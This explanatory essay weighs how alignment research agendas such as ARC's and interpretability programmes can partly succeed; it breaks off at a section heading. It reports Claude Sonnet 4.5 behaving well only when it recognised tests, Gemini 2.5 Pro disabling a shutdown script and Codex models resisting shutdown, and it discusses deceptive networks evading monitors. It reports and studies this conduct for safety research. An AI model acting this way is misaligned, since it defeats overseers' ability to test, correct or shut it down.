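# Conjunctive and modular alignment research agendas: how to judge and improve the chance of partial success

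## What makes a research agenda conjunctive or modular

### Alignment and its research agendas

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. A common definition, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites, also covers an AI's goals and values. Most current work concerns only behaviour, because scientists still know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any.

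Researchers also disagree about what "alignment" covers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its users or developers want. Social Judiciousness concerns the effects of deployed systems on society, such as misinformation or unfair treatment. Takeover Avoidance concerns future systems that might pursue their own aims and escape human control, and the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in that context, around 2016. Anyone who judges a research plan has to know which ideal it serves, because a result can count as progress under one and as a setback under another. For example, training language models to make up fewer facts helps against misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object to it because it makes the systems more competent.

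A research agenda is a plan that names a goal and the results that should lead to it. Alignment has dozens of them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by the research group Arb, sums up most of them in a sentence or two, and warns that each entry got only about two hours of work. The website version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, adds a "theory of change", which explains how the work should improve safety. Pragmatic interpretability applies light tools for inspecting the inside of a model to concrete safety problems, and its theory of change is that researchers who work on such problems can quickly build monitoring and control tools with a measurable effect. Other agendas have more to achieve. The learning-theoretic agenda aims for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, a definition in that theory of when two agents are aligned, a translation between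 the theory's concepts and human ones, and formal requirements for a training method.

Each finding, tool or proof on such a list is a sub-result. A funder cannot tell from the list alone whether the goal requires every item, or whether the first two would be worth having without the others. The first question is about how the sub-results combine, and it can be treated with simple mathematics.

### How sub-results combine

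An imaginary agenda has four sub-results, A, B, C and D, each with a 60% chance of success, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. For now, we assume the four are independent, meaning that learning about one does not change the odds of the others.

The agenda is conjunctive if it reaches its goal only when all four parts succeed. Its chance of success is then the product of the separate chances, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1296, or about 13%. People tend to overestimate such chances because they start from the 60% and adjust too little.

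Suppose instead that A, B, C and D are four different ways to reach the same goal, so any one of them suffices. The structure is then disjunctive. The agenda fails only if all four fail, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0256, so the chance of success is about 97%.

A goal can also require a minimum number of the sub-results, no matter which ones. An example would be a safety argument that rests on agreement between several tests but can still be made if one of them doesn't work out. If at least three of the four sub-results must succeed, the chance of reaching the goal is about 48%. The chance that exactly three succeed is 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.3456, since any one of the four may be the failure, and adding the 0.1296 chance that all four succeed gives 0.4752. If two are enough, the chance rises to 82%.

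The formulas below apply to n independent sub-results that each succeed with probability p. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

| Structure | Engineers' name | Chance of reaching the goal | Four sub-results at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal needs all n (conjunctive) | Series | pⁿ | 13% |
| The goal needs at least k of n | k-out-of-n | sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n | 48% for k = 3, 82% for k = 2 |
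| Any one suffices (disjunctive) | Parallel, or redundant | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 97% |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, uses terms from logic in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It says its subproblems combine "conjunctively" in some places, where all of them must be solved, and "disjunctively" in others, where solving any one is enough.

The arithmetic comes from reliability engineering, the study of how likely a device is to do its job. A US Department of Defense reliability handbook credits the wartime team behind the V-1 missile with what was probably the first reliability model. The rule of multiplying the parts' reliabilities to get the device's reliability is named after the engineer Robert Lusser. His colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out that n parts with the same reliability p give pⁿ.

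McGraw-Hill's *Reliability* (2021), a textbook chapter, illustrates all three structures with vehicles. A car needs both its engine and its transmission (series), but it can stop with either its front or its rear brakes (parallel). A truck with eight tyres can still drive on four (k-out-of-n). Series and parallel systems are special cases of the k-out-of-n system, with k equal to n for series and 1 for parallel. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards institute's online handbook, adds a standby model, in which a spare part stays off until the main one fails. A funder who plans to pay for a second research route only if the first fails is using this model.

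*Reliability* (2002), a University of Texas chapter, points out that the engineering term "series" describes how one component's failure affects the whole system, not how the components are arranged. Four teams working side by side on A, B, C and D therefore form a series system if the goal needs all four results, even though they are working in parallel in the everyday sense.

In an example from the same chapter, changing the definition of success changes a system's structure without changing its equipment. A stereo has a CD player that works with probability 0.97, an amplifier with probability 0.99 and two speakers with probability 0.98 each. If the owner insists on both speakers, all four components must work, and the reliability is 92%. If sound from either speaker is enough, the speakers form a parallel pair inside a series system, and the reliability rises to 96%.

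A research agenda can gain in the same way, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that C and D may be alternative ways to supply the same thing, so the full goal needs only one of them. The chance of reaching the full goal is then 0.6 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), about 30% instead of 13%. The second is that the full goal may need both C and D, but the designers decide in advance that A, B and either C or D would be enough for a weaker goal, called a fallback target. The chance of reaching at least the fallback target is also about 30%, but the chance of reaching the full goal is still 13%. An assessor who reads "30%" in a proposal should therefore check whether it refers to the full goal or the fallback target.

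### What "modular" can mean

People who call a research agenda modular may have any of three properties in mind, and an agenda can have one without the others.

People often call an agenda modular when different teams can work on its parts without knowing much about each other's progress, as programmers can when they write separate modules of a large piece of software. This makes it easier to hire people and keep to a schedule. It doesn't change the formulas, so a conjunctive agenda divided among four teams still has a 13% chance of reaching its goal.

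"Modular" can also mean that the parts succeed or fail independently, as the four-part example assumes. Working on the parts separately does not guarantee this. Two separate teams that rely on the same mistaken assumption will fail together. The assumption is then a common cause, meaning a single fact that affects whether several sub-results succeed. The Texas chapter describes a spacecraft with three computers that vote on each answer. If each computer is 90% reliable, the three together are 97% reliable, but a bug in a program that all three run would cancel the gain. Similarly, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that several safety techniques with exactly the same failure modes protect no better than one. When the parts are not independent, the multiplication rule needs conditional probabilities, so each factor after the first becomes the chance that a part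 succeeds given that all the earlier parts have.

The remaining meaning concerns usefulness. B may be worth having even if A, C and D are never achieved, because it reduces some risk by itself or because researchers outside the agenda can build on it. A sub-result's stand-alone value is what it is worth in that situation. ARC makes this kind of claim when it says that some of its research "can be independently motivated", apart from the larger plan. For someone who wants to know what would remain if an agenda fell short, the agenda is modular when its parts have stand-alone value.

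Tasks can be done separately and have independent odds of success even when completing only some of them is worth nothing. For example, a family owns a chest with four padlocks, and each key, if it still exists, is in a different relative's house. Each relative can search alone, and finding one key doesn't change the odds of finding another. Yet three keys won't open the chest, so finding only three leaves the family no better off than if nobody had looked. If the padlocks were on four separate chests, the work and the odds would be the same, but each key found would open a chest.

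A part of an agenda can also be useful on its own even if its chance of success isn't independent of the other parts'. If all four keys hung in one shed, a single fire could destroy them all, but any key someone rescued would still open its own chest.

In the four-part agenda, all four sub-results succeed about 13% of the time and all four fail less than 3% of the time, so about 84% of the time some succeed and others fail. If the parts are useful only together (a conjunctive agenda), these mixed outcomes are worth no more than total failure, but if each part is useful alone (a modular agenda), they all have some value. Partial success requires that the completed sub-results reduce risk or help other work, so an agenda can complete three of its four parts without achieving it.

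A well-built agenda can be both conjunctive and modular, because "conjunctive" describes what the goal needs and "modular" describes what the parts are worth. Suppose the four chests hold the four volumes of a family diary. Each volume is worth reading on its own, but the complete set is worth more than the sum of the volumes' stand-alone values. This extra value is the completion bonus. A plan is fully all-or-nothing if all of its value lies in the completion bonus.

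The standard reliability formulas cannot show any of this, because they treat each component and the whole system as either working or failed. The truck on four tyres counts as working, although according to McGraw-Hill it may drive worse than it would on eight. Engineers have richer models for such cases, and *Modeling and Analysis of Multi-Component Systems* describes one in which a system can have one or more partially failed states. Someone assessing a research agenda similarly needs to judge what each incomplete set of sub-results would be worth.

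That judgement can be negative. Reliability models normally assume that adding a working component never makes a system worse. This assumption is safe for most machines but less safe for research results. If Jha and colleagues are right about the tension between alignment ideals, a sub-result that makes AI systems more competent could do harm from the standpoint of Takeover Avoidance without the safeguard that should accompany it.

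Partial success of an agenda also differs from partial alignment of an AI system. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" but argues that partial alignment of a superintelligence would still probably end in catastrophe. If this argument is right, a sub-result whose only use is to make a superintelligent system somewhat better behaved would have little value on its own. A half-finished agenda could still be valuable, though, because the finished half might be a test that exposes a dangerous system or a proof that a popular method cannot work.

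## Mapping what depends on what in an agenda

An assessor has to decide which results the goal needs before calculating a figure like the 13% for A, B, C and D. Research agendas seldom state this explicitly. The information is usually scattered across papers, blog posts and comment threads written at different times, so the assessor has to piece together a map of the goal, the sub-results and what the goal would lose if each sub-result failed.

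### The procedure

1. State the goal precisely, with its deadline if it has one.
2. List the sub-results that the agenda sets out to produce.
3. List separately the conditions that the goal needs but that nobody in the agenda is working on. These can be facts about the world, adoption by AI developers, or time.
4. For each link between a sub-result and the goal, ask: "If this fails, what is lost?"
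5. Mark alternative routes and optional parts.
6. Ask the agenda's authors to correct the map.

ARC makes a good worked example. Since 2024 its researchers have described their plan in three different ways, a former colleague has published objections, and ARC researchers have replied.

### ARC's goal

Developers usually test an AI system by running it many times and counting the failures, but this doesn't work for very rare failures. In an example from David Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), a tester can run the system only 10,000 times. If the chance of a catastrophe is lower than one in 10,000, the tester will probably see none, and can't tell whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. An AI system that behaves well until it sees an opportunity to seize power would pass such a test. ARC wants to calculate the chance of a catastrophe from the network's weights,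 which are the numbers that training adjusts, and then train the network until the calculated chance is acceptably small.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) state its goal in different ways. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post in which one researcher speaks only for himself, describes the goal as an aligned AI system that costs developers only a manageable amount extra. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, defines the most ambitious goals as three technical abilities: finding explanations for the behaviour of trained networks automatically and efficiently, doing this for networks trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. His deadline is the point when broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's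 agenda* (2025) would count it as a success if ARC had a formal framework for explanations that it could convincingly apply to neural networks.

A result can be essential to one of these goals and unnecessary for another, so an assessor has to choose a goal before drawing any links. The goal in *A Mike's-Eye View* is the best starting point, because it is the only one that ends with an aligned AI system.

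### The five ingredients

Each step of the plan uses the output of the one before. As training adds structure to the network, ARC's tools would detect each piece and turn it into advice for an estimator. The estimator would combine this advice with a description of the inputs the network will receive, and calculate the chance of catastrophic behaviour. Further training would then reduce that chance. *A Mike's-Eye View* lists four ingredients that ARC needs for this, and an optional fifth.

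The estimator has to predict a network's behaviour without assuming that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. The post illustrates this with the question of whether numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 for even and −1 for odd, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 even and 480 odd, a total of +40. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates the average at 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator, which it calls "mechanistic", starts from a general reason to expect an average of zero. It keeps zero as its guess for every unchecked number, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the idea understandably appeals to people who worry about deception, because a deceptive network may behave well in every case that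 anyone has checked.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) introduced the matching sampling principle, the belief this work depends on. In its average-case form, the principle is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling on random networks of that type.

ARC has its strongest results here. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. Its algorithm calculates, layer by layer, each unit's average activity, how the units vary together, and a series of corrections for departures from a bell curve, without running any inputs through the network. For a network with n units per layer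 and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. When ε is small enough, the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n.

In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once the researchers included the highest-order corrections. The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%.

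Trained networks are a harder problem, because training gives them structure that random networks lack. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from the no-coincidence principle, the belief that every surprising pattern has a reason. *A computational no-coincidence principle* illustrates this with the digits of π. If 3 made up 11% of them instead of 10%, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. Similarly, if a trained network departs far from what the estimator predicts for random networks, some structure in the network should explain the departure. ARC's best guess is that this structure can be described through a form of compression. For example, the game-playing network AlphaZero has a very large number of weights, but in principle it could be recreated from the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed.

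According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post, many of these ideas are half-baked, and ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Its author would consider good toy examples a huge win and continued failure a huge red flag. In the comments on his own post, Christiano agrees that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks.

The third ingredient is a way to handle real-world data. No formula describes what people type into a chatbot, and nobody can deduce facts such as how often they ask for help with homework. ARC therefore accepts sampling for facts about the data and insists on mechanistic analysis only for the network. It treats the two differently because training optimises the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimised the data in this way. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve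 with a known spread and an unknown average. ARC would estimate the average from samples, then calculate what the network does on that bell curve. The error is smaller than in ordinary sampling for any number of samples, though it shrinks at the same rate as samples are added. ARC has spent very little time on such problems, but the post reports that within a few months they went from something nobody knew how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions.

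ARC also needs an alignment target, a mathematical function that scores how good a network's outputs are. The function may be slow and impractical, as long as it is well defined. According to the post, the most plausible version describes an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The function would have to reward the AI for making the world better, not for persuading the user that the world is better. The post calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and predicts that ARC won't be able to test techniques for it for years.

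The gap extends beyond ARC. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, this research helps people verify and control behaviour, while other methods specify which behaviour they want. How the two should fit together remains an open question.

The optional ingredient is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would detect when a network produces a good result for the wrong reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and an AI system that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If the system predicts a picture of a safe diamond, the diamond may really be safe, or someone may be about to tamper with the cameras. A detector would flag the second case because the usual explanation for the picture no longer holds. Nobody has yet formulated this idea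 as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

### Conditions that nobody is working on

All five ingredients are research problems, but the plan also depends on things that no researcher at ARC is trying to produce. An assessor can easily miss these because no team reports progress on them.

ARC's agenda depends on developers adopting its tools, but none of the five ingredients includes persuading them to do so. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so *A Mike's-Eye View* concludes that ARC has to watch the network while it trains. A company would therefore have to run ARC's tools throughout training, at extra cost, rather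 than train a model as usual and send it to ARC for inspection afterwards.

ARC's plan for real-world data assumes that nobody has designed the data to mislead. A footnote makes an exception for "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful examples. That exception is another condition and belongs on the map next to Christiano's deadline.

Sometimes a condition comes to light only through criticism. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, when ARC hoped to explain any behaviour it observed in a network. He pointed out that some behaviours have no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, and all one can say about the network is that the two words usually appeared together in its training data. ARC called such brute facts "empirical regularities". If ARC accepted too many of them,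 it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as one, and would then fail to notice a deceptive model.

An ARC researcher first replied that a more limited goal might be enough for the research to be useful, but after further thought conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, because any model realistic enough to pose alignment problems will have learned from real-world data. The 2026 list includes handling such data as a separate ingredient.

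### What each failure would cost

The answers to "If this fails, what is lost?" give the map its structure.

| Ingredient | Link to the goal | What is lost if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators that work from the weights | Required | The whole pipeline, since there is no estimate to train against |
| Finding structure during training | Required | Reliable estimates for trained networks |
| Handling real-world data | Required for systems such as chatbots | Estimates outside settings with formally defined inputs, such as board games |
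| Something to align to | Required, though a narrower definition of catastrophe may do for a weaker goal | The target of the training |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Listed as optional | A way to tell good outcomes from faked ones |

The pipeline can run without anomaly detection, but the fourth ingredient, a function that scores outcomes, may need it. The function has to distinguish a good world from one that only looks good, and *A Mike's-Eye View* mentions that anomaly detection would be valuable for this.

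In the comments under his post, Christiano describes a partial substitute for anomaly detection. People could ask the estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the estimate should rise sharply when an AI begins a takeover attempt. This would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover. To handle that case, he says, ARC would have to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations. An assessor should therefore mark anomaly detection as optional if the goal covers only detectable takeovers. Otherwise, the map should include anomaly detection or an equivalent as a requirement.

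The ingredients also differ in how easily ARC can share the work, and estimation is easy to divide among outside researchers. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests asking one academic to extend the results to transformers (the type of network behind today's chatbots), a second to work on Turing machines, and a third to try a problem from condensed matter physics. ARC has also launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd for outsiders to improve its algorithms for random MLPs. ARC's earlier work was harder for outsiders to join. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting researcher recalls having trouble turning one of ARC's older problems into concrete experiments on current models.

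The problems about real-world data still require too much background for outsiders, although ARC's researcher thinks some could be separated out with more preparation. Work on what to align to requires understanding both ARC's methods and the wider field of alignment, and few people do. Outside help will therefore go mostly to the first ingredient, the estimation work, which many people can share. But the goal is still conjunctive. If twenty academics produced good estimators for twenty kinds of random network, ARC would learn a great deal, but it still couldn't estimate how often a trained chatbot will do something catastrophic with real users.

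### The 2024 diagram and Christiano's two bets

ARC's 2024 diagram of its research looks quite different from the five ingredients. Its root is "heuristic explanations", mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does, which computers would find and use. Arrows lead from there to two applications. Low probability estimation calculates the chance of rare outputs, and "mechanism distinction" tells apart different causes of the same output. Further arrows lead from these applications to the two problems ARC wanted to solve, which were keeping an AI system aligned in situations unlike its training (alignment robustness) and making it report what it really believes (eliciting latent knowledge).

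Each arrow means only that solving one problem should help to solve another, so the diagram doesn't show whether a problem needs all of its subproblems solved or only one. For example, alignment robustness could benefit from both low probability estimation and mechanism distinction. Suppose each has an independent 60% chance of success. The chance of achieving alignment robustness is then 36% if it requires both and 84% if either is enough. ARC's text describes them as two ways explanations could help, which favours the higher figure, but an assessor would still need to confirm this with ARC.

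The diagram is also out of date. In 2025, ARC reorganised its research around outperforming sampling, a goal Neyman and colleagues describe as more concrete than its earlier ones. Anomaly detection was ARC's main route to mechanism distinction in 2024, but by 2026 it was optional. A map therefore needs a date, because an assessor who combines documents from different years may draw a plan that nobody is following.

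Christiano reduces the plan to two big bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely true. Experimental results often surprise mathematicians and physicists, but in nearly every case they have eventually understood the result well enough for their calculations to agree with it.

His second bet is that finding good explanations for the behaviour of neural networks is feasible, and he gives it less than even odds. People have found and reliably explained thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, now finds far more complicated behaviours. ARC hopes that gradient descent can also find the explanations, without much more effort than it took to find the behaviours.

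The two bets cover most of the uncertainty Christiano sees, but not everything the goal requires. If both succeed, ARC can explain networks, but someone still has to decide what to align them to. One commenter under his post argues that what a person wanted depends on their purpose, their mistakes and the circumstances, and that no fact inside the model can settle it. Christiano accepts that some philosophical work would remain, though he expects finding explanations to be the main bottleneck. Multiplying the probabilities of the two bets therefore doesn't give the chance of an aligned AI system. Christiano's own estimate of about 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals also takes the deadline into account.

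The second bet also depends on the first, since ARC can fully succeed at finding explanations only if they exist. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance that explanations exist and a 40% chance that ARC will find them. The assessor should multiply these numbers only if 40% is the chance of finding explanations given that they exist. If the 40% already includes the possibility that they don't exist, multiplying counts that doubt twice.

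The same mistake is harder to spot when one problem has several names. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) discusses "safe distillation", in which people have a slow AI system they trust and a fast one they don't, and want to know when the fast system would give a different answer without waiting for the slow one. ARC treated this as a step towards anomaly detection, but it is a special case of another problem ARC was studying, how to detect catastrophes quickly using a reliable but slow detector. Matolcsi found a similar overlap in low probability estimation. One version of it would extract a scheming AI's own estimate of when its chance to strike will come, which is more or less the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Mapping one problem as two separate requirements makes the plan look less likely to succeed than it is, while mapping it as two alternative routes makes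 the plan look more likely to succeed.

### Letting the authors correct the map

Even insiders can get a map wrong. Soon after joining ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write up its plans, but he kept putting it off because he could never describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of the agenda. He published his account after he left, with ARC's support, and warned that it probably contained serious misrepresentations. A 2026 reply in the comments, evidently by Christiano, shows how much of the map had changed since then.

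A central problem in Matolcsi's account was capacity allocation. An automatic search for explanations has a limited budget and has to spend it on behaviour that might hide deception. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory. Matolcsi saw no solution, and thought ARC couldn't explain anything interesting without one.

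According to the 2026 reply, ARC no longer seems to need capacity allocation. It now wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would handle the countless unimportant details when a question requires them. ARC has also narrowed what it accepts as an empirical regularity. In 2025, it was prepared to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. It now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about data from an unknown source. The reply admits that these changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. An assessor using the old dependency map would therefore misidentify which steps carry the greatest risk.

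New results can also change a map. Matolcsi's biggest worry about low probability estimation was whether it worked at all. In 2025, ARC's only practical method did worse than importance sampling, an established technique that concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause the rare event. Wu and colleagues have since beaten sampling and three other methods at estimating low probabilities, so the worry is now much weaker for random networks, though it still applies to trained language models.

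ARC's corrections don't answer all of Matolcsi's objections. In an example he takes from Christiano, an AI behaves well until someone shows it the prime factors of a particular enormous number that no computer can yet factor. The correct factors are astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs that people construct, so the estimated chance of catastrophe is also astronomically small. Training against that estimate is unlikely to change the AI's plan. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged the problem and that, as far as he knew, nobody had proposed a solution.

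His doubts about anomaly detection also stand. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond is safe for a very unusual reason, so the detector may raise a false alarm. The detector may also miss a real threat. If an AI has always done whatever would bring it more power, it is arguably acting for its usual reason when it turns on its operators. The critic and the authors largely agree about this ingredient, since *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that its author can't begin to explain how anomaly detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

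## Testing whether a part is useful when the rest fails

A dependency map shows how a sub-result's failure would affect the goal, but not the sub-result's stand-alone value, which is what would be left if it succeeded and the rest of the agenda failed. Researchers often claim such value in proposals because a line about other uses is easy to add.

An assessor can check the claim by asking four questions, assuming for each that every other sub-result has failed and that nobody will try again.

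1. Is there a named user? "AI developers" is too vague. The proposal should name a team and a decision that the team would make differently.
2. Would that user adopt the result without the rest of the agenda? The user already has other methods, so the result has to be better or cheaper than those.
3. Does it reduce risk, or does it only advance knowledge? Knowledge can still count as partial success if it helps other work, but then someone has to do that work.
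4. Could it do harm alone? It could create false assurance, meaning confidence in a system's safety that the evidence doesn't justify, or it could help developers make AI systems more capable.

Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts, is a good subject for these tests because its researchers have publicly debated whether an unfinished version is worth having.

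### Full understanding and partial tools

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts, and for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that do one job. The most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a whole model, so that people know everything it computes and why.

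Partial tools do much less. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations, such as whether the model is lying. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept while the model runs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations down into a long list of possible concepts, only a few of which are active at any moment.

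Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to pursue the full aim, but in December 2025 it announced a turn to what it calls "pragmatic" interpretability. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable version of it in today's models (a "proxy task"), and try the simplest techniques first.

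The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action whenever it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team built a steering vector for the model's awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but Nanda emphasised that their simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

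The techniques it beat included sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's team had worked on for much of 2024. The team had judged its progress mainly by approximation error, roughly how much worse a model performs when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The error shrank, but nobody could say how small it had to be before the tool became useful. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that probes built on the autoencoder's concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. But they were good at finding things nobody was looking for, including a hidden goal that other researchers had planted in a model. One part of the ambitious programme was therefore useful on its own, though for a narrower purpose than the team had hoped.

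The team also doubts, for technical reasons, that anyone will finish the full project soon. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns. When researchers switch off one part to see what it does, other parts may compensate. Today's models also produce long chains of reasoning and call outside tools, which makes the computation far more complicated. The team doesn't rule out success with more time, and it wants ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several.

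### Who would use it, and instead of what

Steering against evaluation awareness easily passes the first two tests. The people auditing Sonnet 4.5 used it when their ordinary tests had stopped working, and they could apply the steering vector without waiting for any other interpretability result.

Other uses are harder to confirm. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, describes a hypothetical general practitioner who uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis. This scenario shows what an explanation might be for. To pass the first test, a proposal would also have to name a health service or software company that wants the explanations, and say what a doctor would do differently after reading one.

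A part often fails the second test because its user has a simpler method. In one experiment, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's researchers started by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with this line. A tool for detecting a survival drive in Gemini's activations would have had a named user in this case, but the user wouldn't have needed it.

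Complexity also affects whether a technique is useful. The team warns that each extra layer of complexity means more code and more places for bugs, and adds, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." Adoption takes work even inside the company that develops the methods. When Google DeepMind advertised jobs on a new team that would use model internals to make its products safer, it said this would require research to get interpretability methods into wider practical use.

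To pass this test, a part must be useful without the rest of its agenda, but it can rely on techniques from outside the agenda. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda suggested that a tool that picks up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people get by if other techniques fill the gaps. Such a tool passes the test if those techniques already exist, but not if they are unfinished parts of the same agenda.

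### Knowledge that nobody can use yet

A discovery about one of today's models rarely makes a future model safer by itself. For example, researchers working with Nanda's team found that language models have an internal signal for whether they recognise a person or thing. Changing the signal made models invent facts about unknown names, or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. Google DeepMind's team thinks this finding mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can reveal things researchers didn't expect than for what it revealed about invented facts.

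Defenders of the full aim accept that partial tools are useful sooner. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, gives two reasons to aim for more. First, understanding a model makes it easier to distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is honest or that it is scheming. He compares this to debugging a program with a proper debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once, instead of printing a few values at a time. Second, future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao considers it certain that many pragmatic methods will break at some point.

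Because of this objection, the second test must also specify when the part is useful. Anthropic's auditors had good reason to use their steering vector on Sonnet 4.5, but that is only indirect evidence that the same technique will work on a much more capable model.

Gao also argues that the ambitious programme is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. The circuit had over 1,500 channels, 64 in each head. Gao and his colleagues now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing model. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest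 measures of understanding devised so far.

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. According to *AlgZoo*, the field still isn't close to fully understanding these tiny networks, and understanding networks with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy before anyone can fully understand a large one. ARC hopes the collection will help researchers either reach that point or appreciate how hard the problem is.

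No safety team needs an explanation of a network with 1,408 parameters, so probably only other interpretability researchers would use one. A complete explanation would therefore count as partial success only if some of them built on it. Gao expects that they would. He thinks an interpretable version of GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

One commenter on Gao's post thinks full understanding is unattainable even in principle, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter argues that even answering a single question with certainty would require full understanding, since structure hidden anywhere in the model could invalidate the answer. If the commenter is right, an unfinished explanation is much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. A map of 95% of a model might reveal a hidden goal, but it couldn't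 show that there isn't one in the remaining 5%. A partial explanation therefore has stand-alone value for finding some hidden goals, but the ability to rule them out is part of the completion bonus.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both camps, proposes training an AI assistant to understand a model's internals. In its example, one part of the assistant compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers people's questions using only that list. To predict the model's behaviour well, the assistant has to learn a lot about the model's internal structure, and people can often check its answers. The approach could produce useful tools early, but users have to trust an assistant that they don't fully understand either.

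### When a part does harm alone

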